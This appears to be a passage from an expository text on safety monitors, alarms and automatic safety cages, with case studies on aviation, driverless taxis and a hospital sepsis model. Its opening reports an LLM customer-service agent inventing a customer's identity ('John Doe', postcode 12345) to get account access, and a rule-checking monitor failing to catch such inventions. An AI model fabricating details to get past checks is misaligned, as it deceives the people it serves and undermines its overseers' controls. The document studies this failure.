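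A monitor can block most unsafe actions, and the agent may still rarely complete its task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on airline and retail customer-service tasks. A second copy of the same model checked each proposed action against the company's rules and sent violations back for revision. In the best case, the checker intercepted 94% of rule-breaking proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules.

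The checker did not cause that figure. In the retail tasks, the larger model completed 21.2% of tasks without it, none of them within the rules. With the checker, it completed 21.5%, and 0.6% of all tasks were completed within the rules. Most of the remaining violations involved invented customer details. In one run, a customer hesitated to identify himself, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system gave it access. A text-based checker could not reliably distinguish identifiers the customer had supplied from ones the model had invented. Checking also increased the amount of text the models processed by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

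Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in this field for *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). They rate run-time monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They gave the lowest evidence grade to seven of the field's nine main claims. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings, so later studies could well produce very different numbers.

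### A Navy classifier that retrained itself

The runway detector's model was fixed throughout its test. Experiments on models that keep learning are much harder to find. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) collected 262 papers on validating systems that plan and act over many steps, and classed only 14 as addressing whether a system stays valid over time.

An early experiment came from a US Navy aviation laboratory in Lakehurst, which hoped to track aircraft automatically on carrier decks. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) tested their design on small grey images of handwritten digits, rotated by different angles to simulate drift.

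The design gives each classifier two sets of weights, which are the parameters that training adjusts. The active weights keep learning from incoming images while the reserved weights stay fixed. The active set replaces the reserved set only if three conditions hold:

1. A human supervisor approves, unless the operators have switched off this requirement.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
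3. The old weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operators have told the system to maximise performance.

The second condition is harder to check. The system keeps a labelled test set, which can show whether the new weights have forgotten old images. Nobody labels the live images, so accuracy on them can't be measured directly, and the researchers used "trust scores" as a proxy. One score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, and here the error tended to grow as the digits were rotated further from the angles used in training.

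In one experiment, a classifier learned from 80 images of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It then scored 100% on 1,000 images rotated by 10 to 20 degrees and 22% on images rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Both sets were outside its training range, so a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar image would have rejected 1,000 correct answers in the first set. It was more useful to know how unfamiliar an image could be before accuracy fell sharply.

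The researchers then rotated the digits step by step while a group of classifiers retrained itself. When the images changed quickly, retraining made no significant difference. When they changed slowly, retraining with fast replacement of old data kept accuracy higher well outside the original range. Without retraining, or with slow replacement, the system's confidence eventually fell low enough for the monitor to raise an alert.

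A likely reason for the difference is that the system added images to its training data after labelling them confidently. Most of those labels are right if a digit has turned only a little since the last update, but many are wrong after a large turn, and the system then trains on its errors. Speed may not have been the cause, however, because the "quick" stream turned by 10 degrees at each step and the "slow" one by 5 to 20 degrees, so the two overlapped. Each result is also an average of only three runs.

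Goodman and colleagues showed that the trust scores rose and fell with accuracy. They did not report how often the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a real decline. The parts of the design meant to predict future performance and certify the system were left for later experiments.

### Later work on models that keep learning

In 2025, Schirmer and colleagues published a monitor for adapting models that limits false alarms, which the Navy design did not. Their alarm also has a different purpose. Adaptation only postpones the point at which a model becomes too poor to use, and the alarm is meant to alert operators when the model has reached that point and needs proper retraining.

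*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead restricts the updates. It starts with a controller that behaves safely on an old task. Engineers list the safe actions for every state in which some action is dangerous. A program then calculates how far each parameter can move before the controller might choose an unlisted action.

Suppose that in one such state the score for the safe action is 3a and the score for the dangerous one is 2b, with both parameters equal to 1. The controller picks the action with the higher score. If each parameter may change by at most r, the safe score is at least 3(1 − r) and the dangerous score at most 2(1 + r). The safe action therefore wins whenever

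3(1 − r) > 2(1 + r), or r < 0.2.

Any gradient-based method can then train the controller on a new task, as long as the program returns every parameter to its permitted range after each step. In two small grid worlds, where an agent had to avoid hazards such as holes in a frozen lake, controllers trained this way kept their safe behaviour on the old task. Some controllers trained with an established method that only penalises changes to important parameters lost that behaviour.

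This is a proof about the controller's choices, not an error rate, so it holds for every update inside the range. But it depends on the engineers' list, so if the ice melts and a listed action becomes dangerous, the controller will keep choosing it. The calculation also becomes more conservative as networks get deeper, which shrinks the permitted range, and a grid world is much simpler than an aircraft. Anisimov and colleagues prefer this method to a shield, partly because a shield's corrections can hide forgetting by the controller.

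Monitors can also learn, and retraining them can undo some of what they learned earlier. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts a system's path and raises an alarm if that path looks unsafe. In one case study, three of the laser readings used to measure distance were missing. Retraining the monitor's predictor on the new data improved its predictions on the difficult parts of the course but made them worse on the rest. The researchers had to combine the old and new predictors to bring accuracy almost back to normal.

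In one simulation in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, stopping at the alarm cut the share of runs that left the safe region from 43% to 23%. Retraining the controller and its certificate together, as described earlier, addressed the cause and almost eliminated such runs.

None of these studies repeats the runway experiment with a detector that changes, but the experiment's design suggests what would happen. The operating-conditions monitor would need no changes after an update, since it uses only the aircraft's position and attitude. The unusual-input monitor would still compare images with the old training set, so it might reject foggy pictures that the new detector had learned to handle. The model-error monitor's boxes describe the old detector's internal values, which may be quite different for the same runway after retraining. The researchers would have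 to redraw the boxes and remeasure all three rates.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, recommends this kind of joint test. After an update, developers should test the new controller together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback, because changing the controller can upset the monitor's calibration. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes renewing safety claims after an update as a research gap, and warns that successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe.

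### Chosen shifts and unforeseen ones

The verdict of a laboratory test can depend on the conditions chosen for it. In the runway study, the unusual-input monitor missed no errors under heavy noise but missed 85% of them under medium frosted blur, so testing only one of these kinds of damage would have hidden the difference.

An operator who wants one overall figure has to weight the results by how common each condition is. If the monitor misses errors on a share rᵢ of images in condition i, and that condition makes up a share pᵢ of all images, the overall residual hazard is

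p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ.

For the unusual-input monitor, r was 16.1% on clean images and 32.7% under medium frosted blur. If 5% of a camera's images are blurred like this and the rest are clean, the residual hazard is 16.9%. If a scratched lens cover blurs 30% of them, it is 21.1%. Laboratory tests can measure r for each condition, but p, the share of images in that condition, has to be measured where the system operates, and it changes with drift. A condition that nobody tested has no measured r, so the sum leaves it out as if it could not happen.

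*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested guards for agents that change records in a database. An agent might read that a dataset has passed its checks and decide to release it, but someone else may alter the record before the agent acts. One guard blocked the action if the record had changed in any way. It let through no unsafe changes under the safety conditions the researchers had declared, but it blocked 80% of the actions that were still harmless, for example after someone had only added an audit note. A second guard rechecked the declared conditions just as the agent changed the record. It also let through no unsafe changes in 3,520 trials, and it blocked none of the harmless actions.

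The second guard scored perfectly on the measures used for the runway monitors. The researchers then tested it on five more hazards that its rules did not cover, and it stopped none of them.

More trials under the declared conditions would not have revealed this. Even for learned monitors, engineers often test with artificially altered data, which takes few resources and gives clear results. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend such tests in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, but note that nobody yet fully understands how widely these monitors work. They also recommend that operators keep logs after release so that engineers can study failures the monitors missed.

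## Warnings and the people who must act on them

In the laboratory tests, an error counted as caught once a monitor flagged it. In service, the monitor often alerts a person, who must respond correctly and in time to keep the error harmless.

### From a score to an action

For each decision, most monitors compute a score, such as the gap between two speed readings. Engineers choose a threshold, and a score beyond it triggers an alert. The operator then has to notice the alert, believe it, choose a response and carry it out.

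Losses at each step multiply. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of errors. Operators notice 95% of those alerts, believe 80% of the ones they notice, and respond correctly and in time to 90% of the ones they believe. The whole chain then stops 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 of the errors, or about 62%. (The percentages are invented.)

The steps also take time. In the earlier example, a tailwind pushed the drone towards a line of trees at 14 metres per second while its model gave a speed of 10. In the table, the operator is assumed to start braking 2.7 seconds after the alarm, roughly the average for drivers in experiments with automated cars.

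| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between speed readings lasts long enough to trigger the alarm | 3.0 s | 42 m |
| The operator notices, understands and starts to brake | 2.7 s | 38 m |
| The drone brakes to a stop | 3.5 s | 24.5 m |
| Total | 9.2 s | about 104 m |

If the tailwind starts any closer to the trees than that, the operator cannot prevent the crash. A one-second wait before the alarm would save 28 metres, but more of the brief, harmless gaps would then set it off.

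Messages also differ in the response they require. A warning alerts an operator to a problem while the system stays in control, so the operator may have time to check it. A request to take over requires a person to assume the task by a deadline. A report to the maker or the regulator can't affect the current flight, but it can lead them to ground the fleet or correct the design, which may take days or months.

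### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong, and that a monitor flags 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. In 100,000 decisions, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 right ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 alerts, or about 1 in 56, point to a wrong decision.

A more sensitive monitor would hardly help. Even if it flagged every wrong decision, only 1 alert in 51 would be real. To make half the alerts real, engineers would have to cut the share of correct decisions that it flags from 5% to about 0.09%. About one in four of the runway monitors' alerts was real, but only because the detector they checked was wrong on a fifth of the images.

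Engineers could require two monitors to agree before the operator gets an alert. If each has the same error rates and their mistakes are independent, both will flag 81 of the 100 wrong decisions and about 250 right ones, so about 1 alert in 4 will be real. The pair will miss 19 errors, compared with 10 for a single monitor.

The same arithmetic makes drift hard for the operator to notice. If wrong decisions become ten times as common, the single monitor's alerts rise by only 15%, from 5,085 to 5,850.

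Ignoring such alerts can be reasonable. If there are 55 false alerts for every real one, checking an alert costs 10 dollars of somebody's time, and an uncaught error costs 400 dollars, then each check saves only about 7 dollars on average, less than it costs. The calculation changes if an error can kill someone, but the operator still has to find the real alert among the false ones.

### How quickly drivers take over

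Most of the measurements come from automated cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. At level 2 the driver must watch the road throughout and step in when needed, even if the car gives no warning. At level 3 the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies that had 4,556 participants in total. They defined take-over time as the interval between a request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first intervention. The studies yielded 520 average take-over times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects drivers using the time available.

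To isolate causes, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | no handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed | alert, no other task | +1.19 s* |
| Visual task, hands free | no other task | +0.29 s |
| Request by sound | request by a visual signal only | −1.41 s* |
| Second take-over | first take-over | −1.00 s |

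*Five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays a driver's response to a takeover request much more than watching a film on a fixed screen does. Response times measured in the laboratory may also be too short to predict those on the road, because participants who have just had one request respond a second faster to the next, while the owner of a reliable car might go months between requests.

Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, compares the simulator figures with 1,143 take-overs reported by four car manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. The manufacturers' drivers may have been trained to expect trouble, so ordinary owners might not be as fast.

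An average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), a set of lecture slides, Martens and Zhang cautioned that individual times could be much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers. Times also tended to vary more in studies with longer averages, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

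In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who were reading before the request took an average of 4.33 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has the long right-hand tail typical of such data, about 8% of these drivers would need more than the 7 seconds commonly allowed in this research, and 1% would need more than 10. The situation was not urgent, however, and people may respond faster when it is.

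### Fast responses and good ones

Take-over time ends when the driver first touches the brake or wheel, so it does not measure whether the driver did the right thing. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found that shorter take-over times were associated with harder braking and steering, more wandering within the lane and a moderate increase in crashes.

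This doesn't prove that fast reactions cause crashes, because a sudden hazard can produce both a fast reaction and a collision. But a designer who only shortens reaction times may not make anyone safer. Liang and colleagues similarly report that drivers with little time available respond quickly but tend to overreact.

The two meta-analyses report opposite effects of urgency on response time. Zhang and colleagues found faster responses in urgent situations, with an average of 2.25 seconds compared with 3.95 seconds when urgency was low. In the 51-study analysis, urgent requests were associated with take-over times 36.7% longer. The first result looks more secure because it held up under three methods of analysis. The second seems inconsistent with the same paper's finding that each extra second of available time lengthens the response by 1.8%. The two teams may have classified urgency differently.

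### Long supervision and frequent false alarms

A driver who supervises a car for hours without doing anything may stop paying attention. Liang and colleagues distinguish fatigue, which boredom or hard work can cause, from drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep. Fatigue reduces the mental resources a driver needs to understand what is happening, and drowsiness also slows movement.

The large meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues could not establish how much slower drivers are to respond after two hours of automated driving than after ten minutes. They left out both drowsiness and the length of the automated drive because the original papers often did not report them, although they thought both likely to matter. The nearest figure they give is an extra 1.19 seconds for drivers whose eyes were closed, but it rests on few studies, and having closed eyes is different from staring at a road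 without taking it in.

The evidence on alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond less after many false alarms, is even thinner in this field. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm and may decide not to respond. This is a reason to avoid excessively early requests, but it doesn't show how often drivers would comply after 55 false alarms. Zhang and colleagues compared 18 conditions across studies, but the rate of false alarms was not one of them. There is therefore no measured figure here to compare with the 80% belief rate in the earlier calculation, and anyone who wants to rely on a warning would have to measure that rate with their own operators and alarm rate.

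### Watchkeeper

The British Army's Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of about 11 metres. Its flight computer followed programmed rules and did not use machine learning. On 24 March 2017, Watchkeeper WK043 crashed into Cardigan Bay, off Wales, 20 minutes after take-off. Nobody was hurt.

The official inquiry, the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), counted 21 warnings, cautions and advisories in the last nine minutes of the flight, about one every 26 seconds. At one point seven cautions appeared within three seconds. For each, the crew had to consult reference cards that ran to 263 double-sided pages, 143 of them about alerts. The crew could not act on much of the information in the cards.

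Some of the readings were also physically impossible, with the displayed engine speed swinging between zero and more than 11,000 revolutions per minute. The commander left the control station to ask an engineer what the alerts meant, and a distress call took four minutes to prepare and send. The inquiry panel concluded that the crew was overloaded. In his comments on the report, the Authority's director general wrote that the high rate of alerts can raise workload to unacceptable levels, make errors more likely and distract more than it helps.

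However, the alerts did not cause this crash. The panel listed their frequency and wording as an "other factor", its category for things that played no part in the accident but could contribute to a future one. The drone had two flight computers, Side A and Side B. Side A probably suffered a hardware fault. Control switched to Side B, which was still in standby mode, as if the drone were on the ground, and the crew could have done nothing in flight to save it.

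The crucial warning came before take-off, when fault codes 644 and 649 appeared together in the pre-flight test. Together they meant that Side B had no data link and would never receive the command to leave standby. The instructor told the crew that the codes were normal. Trainers had passed this on by word of mouth, and the two trainee pilots had written it in their notebooks.

The same aircraft had made at least 11 flights with both codes in the previous six weeks. A warning about a lost backup looks like a false alarm whenever the main system works, so each safe landing made the next warning easier to dismiss. The codes were correct, so better sensitivity or a lower false-alarm rate would not have helped.

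The warnings also failed to reach the maker. A maintenance procedure for the codes had existed since August 2013, but the technicians were not using it, and staff of the companies involved were surprised when the inquiry found it. Nobody at the airfield formally reported the codes during pre-flight checks, and there was no mechanism to alert the engineering and design authorities. The panel recommended making alerts fewer and more relevant, and analysing the data after each flight to find trends that trigger no alert.

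This one accident can't show how often alerts overload crews. But the weaknesses were in the cards, the training and the reporting, all of which a drone with a learned controller would also need. Retraining could add a difficulty that Watchkeeper's crews did not have, because an alert might mean something different after each update.

### When the faulty model gives the warning

A learned model can supply its own warning by reporting how uncertain it is. But drift may make its answers worse without changing the uncertainty it reports.

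November's camera pod is an example. Suppose the drone's model estimates the speed at 12 metres per second, give or take 1, and that before the pod was added, the true speed fell within that range 95% of the time. The pod's extra drag reduces the true speed to about 10, but the model's estimate stays the same. If the random errors are as small as before, the true speed now falls within the range only about 2% of the time. A rule that alerts the operator when the reported uncertainty exceeds 1.5 never triggers, because it is still 1.

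A monitor's detection rate can therefore fall far below the rate measured before release, even if the monitor itself doesn't change. Suppose the model's own warnings catch 90% of ordinary errors but only 10% of errors caused by drift. If drift later causes 80% of errors, the overall rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. The operator sees few alerts and may conclude that the system is working well.

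Calibration is a partial answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence. Engineers can check this only against labelled cases from current conditions, because calibration from last season doesn't carry over to the new pod. If they label 10 cases a day, collecting 100 takes at least ten days, and the measured accuracy would still be uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

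*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, notes that the value of even good confidence scores depends on whether later parts of the system act on them. It also notes that human intervention offers limited protection if the operator lacks information, time or authority.

An independent monitor, such as the drone's satellite speed check, addresses the problem more directly when another instrument can measure the same quantity. According to the survey, however, supposedly redundant components may share software, calibration or a power supply.

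An independent monitor can still fail if it checks the wrong thing. Watchkeeper had a separate circuit that compared the health of its two computers. The circuit could detect that one computer, Side B, was running, but not that it was in standby, so it handed control to Side B, which could not fly the aircraft.

### Deadlines and automatic action

If a person has to respond, designers need to decide how much time to allow. Liang and colleagues define this time budget as the predicted take-over time plus a buffer for regaining proper control. From the studies they compared, they calculated an average take-over time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, for a total of 8.65 seconds. A car moving at 120 kilometres per hour travels 288 metres in that time, so it has to detect its limit at least that far ahead.

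Recommendations in those studies ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, which is one reason the review favours a time budget that adapts to the driver and the situation. A car might allow more time in heavy traffic or when the driver's hands are off the wheel. There is solid evidence that wheel and pedal sensors can help predict take-over time, while the use of heart rate and similar signs of mental state is still experimental. Liang and colleagues call adaptive budgets promising and say they need further study, particularly on how large the buffer should be.

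Allowing the driver more time to take over doesn't help when the system doesn't detect that it is failing. A model that has drifted but still reports high confidence sends no takeover request, so the driver can begin to respond only when something visibly goes wrong.

Some people cannot respond to a warning. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in 2016, an automatic system rescued an F-16 after spoken warnings failed to rouse its unconscious pilot. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) say that designers should assume a system will sometimes leave its intended operating conditions, and that it must stay safe there whenever handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

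Automatic action can also come later than a warning. With a correct speed reading, the drone's safety cage can wait until the drone is 24.5 metres from the trees, but the operator needs the alert at least 62 metres away. If the alert comes at that distance and the cage acts only when nobody has braked in time, most false alarms will take some of the operator's attention but will not stop the drone. At the error rates in the earlier calculation, a system that braked at every alert would make about 55 unnecessary stops for each necessary one.

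The 2026 survey notes that stopping is also dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Designers need to take as much care over what triggers a safety response as over the response itself. Watchkeeper had a last-resort mode that would try to fly straight and level if both computers failed, but its monitor registered Side B as working, so the mode was not triggered.

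## What monitors and cages have done in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) probably has the best service record of any safety cage. It takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and gives control back to the pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it, and the US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014.

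Flying into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the Air Force had first tried to prevent it with warnings. An AFRL programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had carried six different ground-warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and many of the warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off.

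### How Auto GCAS works

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, the software uses satellite positioning and motion sensors to place the aircraft on the map, and it draws a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. The F-16 always recovers by rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. If the calculated path would touch the terrain profile plus a safety buffer, the software flies the recovery.

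The designers had to decide how late the system should act. They measured this by the time available, which is the number of seconds left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have pulled up before that point, so an automatic recovery that starts later doesn't interfere with normal flying. The system usually acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

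The minimum safe height depends on how steeply and how fast an aircraft is diving, so a fixed minimum altitude would not have worked as well. At a descent rate of 900 feet per second, a half-second delay uses up 450 feet.

The requirements for Auto GCAS were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if a component it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the whole system off. The order of priority makes sense because the system cannot protect pilots who switch it off, and one pilot told researchers during development that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so.

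### The rescue of May 2016

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona entered a turn of nearly 9 g at more than 400 knots, and the force drained the blood from his brain until he passed out. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor watched from another aircraft.

| Altitude | Event |
|---|---|
| Above 17,000 ft | The pilot loses consciousness |
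| 12,500 ft | The instructor orders him by radio to recover |
| Just above 11,000 ft | A recorded voice in the cockpit warns of low altitude |
| 11,000 ft | The instructor repeats the order more urgently |
| 9,000 ft | The instructor shouts it a third time, and Auto GCAS starts the recovery |
| About 8,000 ft | The recorded voice changes to a command to pull up |

The instructor's three calls took roughly four seconds. The F-16 rolled upright and climbed away, having come within 3,000 feet of the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder on the controls himself. The instructor could not tell at first who or what had saved the aircraft. He and others worked it out after the flight from a recording of the cockpit display, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*.

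The warnings were correct, and the first came before the automatic recovery. They failed because the only person who could act on them was unconscious, so more accurate warnings would not have helped.

### Counting the saves

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest official count, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An earlier AFRL statement gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch gave these numbers as a minimum when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The AFRL page has no date, so its count may differ from Lockheed Martin's only because one is older.

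Calling an event a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In the 2016 case, that judgement is about as clear as it can be. In the first save, in November 2014, the pilot was conscious and helped. He pulled 7 g and recovered at 1,680 feet, roughly 1,300 feet higher than the system would have managed alone. It is harder to say whether he would have pulled up in time without the system. But Auto GCAS acts later than alert pilots normally do, so it seems unlikely that many of the saves were unnecessary.

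The system has already saved more lives than the Air Force forecast. Shapiro reports that in 2016 the Air Force expected it to save 10 pilots and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16.

### Why this record does not settle the case for learning systems

The main controller in these rescues was a human pilot. A cage's safety proof does not depend on how the main controller chooses its commands, but those commands affect how often the cage has to intervene. Pilots already try to avoid hitting the ground, so Auto GCAS has had to rescue only about a dozen aircraft in over a decade.

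AFRL's test programme recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those tests resembled real emergencies, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.18% per recovery. At that rate, a dozen emergencies would carry about a 2% chance of a failure. A learned controller that kept reaching the limit and triggered the cage 10,000 times a year could produce about 18 failures a year at the same rate. An update could also turn a controller that seldom triggers the cage into one that often does.

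The hazard was also of a single known kind, collision with the ground. Terrain is fixed and can be mapped in advance, and the right response is nearly always to climb.

Mid-air collisions are harder to prevent than ground collisions, even for the same laboratory working on the same aircraft. Because the other aircraft moves, AFRL's system needs nine possible manoeuvres instead of one, and the two aircraft have to coordinate their manoeuvres. AFRL demonstrated a version that handles both ground and air collisions in 2017. Years later it had still not entered service, because aircraft on operations had no suitable data link to supply the information its algorithms needed.

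A driverless taxi has both problems, because its hazards move and come in many kinds. Some of them, such as a traffic cone or a police officer's raised hand, were not there when the map was made.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, where drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for one, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. A local television station showed a video of a Waymo car driving around a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October and cited a media report as the reason, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving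 cars passed stopped school buses*.

Waymo identified a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November, eight weeks after the Atlanta incident, and filed a formal recall in December. The company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

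School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing traffic. Education Week (2026) reported that the school district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall.

A preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs one of the later cases. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a stationary school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises cars that need help, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

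In this case the car stopped and requested help, as a cautious design should, and the human assistant gave the wrong answer. A safety cage could have kept the car still for as long as the cage detected an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant replied. But the cage would have had to recognise the stop arm from sensor data, and the car had apparently requested help because it could not do so confidently.

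In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's recall had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the update does not show that the update failed to reduce the risk. Suppose 20 incidents happened in the three school months before the update and 30 in the nine school months after it. Then 60% came after the update, although the monthly rate had halved. If the cars were also driving more miles, the rate per mile would have fallen further. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total, so outsiders cannot calculate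 the real rates. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

A comparison with human drivers needs the same kind of figure. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of illegal passes that school year, and that officials told local media human drivers were responsible for the vast majority. But human drivers cover far more miles in Austin than Waymo does, so these totals alone don't show who is more likely to stop.

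### Closed freeway lanes

Another fault came back after a recall. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars whose software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) mentions several cases in San Francisco and Phoenix. In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes. They had done so 11 times, according to Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026). Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo filed a separate recall that day over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

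Waymo had no finished software fix for the closed-lane recall, so its cars are staying off freeways for now. California had barred them from its freeways a few days before. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

Keeping the cars off freeways narrows their operational design domain, much as the drone's licence kept it over flat ground. The restriction is crude, and passengers lose the faster route, but it takes effect at once, needs only a map of the freeways, and works even if nobody yet understands why the software misreads a closed lane. The updates for school buses and construction zones were meant to preserve the service, but within a year of each one regulators were asking about similar incidents.

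It isn't clear that anything in these cars had drifted. The school-bus fault may have been present from the start and become visible when the school year began. Either way, testing before release had not removed it, and a television station supplied the evidence that prompted the federal investigation. Some of the incidents may have appeared earlier in Waymo's own logs.

### A sepsis alarm in the pandemic

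A clearer but older case of drift comes from the University of Michigan's hospital, where a model warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine. When Covid-19 arrived in the spring of 2020, many patients had a fever from the virus, so fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had before. The model produced spurious alerts, and in April the hospital's clinical AI committee took it out of use.

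The link between inputs and right answers had changed, as it did for the drone with the new camera pod. The hospital reacted within weeks, partly because the pandemic was hard to overlook and staff noticed the nuisance of too many alerts. If the same change had made the model miss patients with sepsis, staff would have received fewer alerts, and someone would have had to check later diagnoses against the alert records to discover the fault.

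Such cases are hard to collect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI monitoring in health care that found little evidence on how to monitor performance and little practical guidance.

### What organisations monitor

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on monitoring machine learning in use: 100 academic papers and 36 blogs, white papers and similar documents from industry. They sorted what people monitor into four areas: the data, the model's behaviour, the computing infrastructure, and responsible use, which includes fairness and privacy. Performance and drift received much more attention than responsible use and had more mature tools. Even these tools commonly rely on proxies such as changes in the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that such proxies can react to harmless shifts and miss harmful ones. Naveed and colleagues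 also found few monitoring tools that were automated and easy to adapt, and concluded that the literature often overlooks the difficulties practitioners face.

A review of publications is a better guide to what people write about than to what they do. A company that monitors nothing has no monitoring method to publish, so monitoring is probably less widespread in practice than the literature suggests.

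The choice of what to monitor also determines what counts as a failure. A fleet operator that tracked only collisions would have recorded no failure on 12 January, because the car that passed the school bus hit nobody.

### Failures that nobody counts

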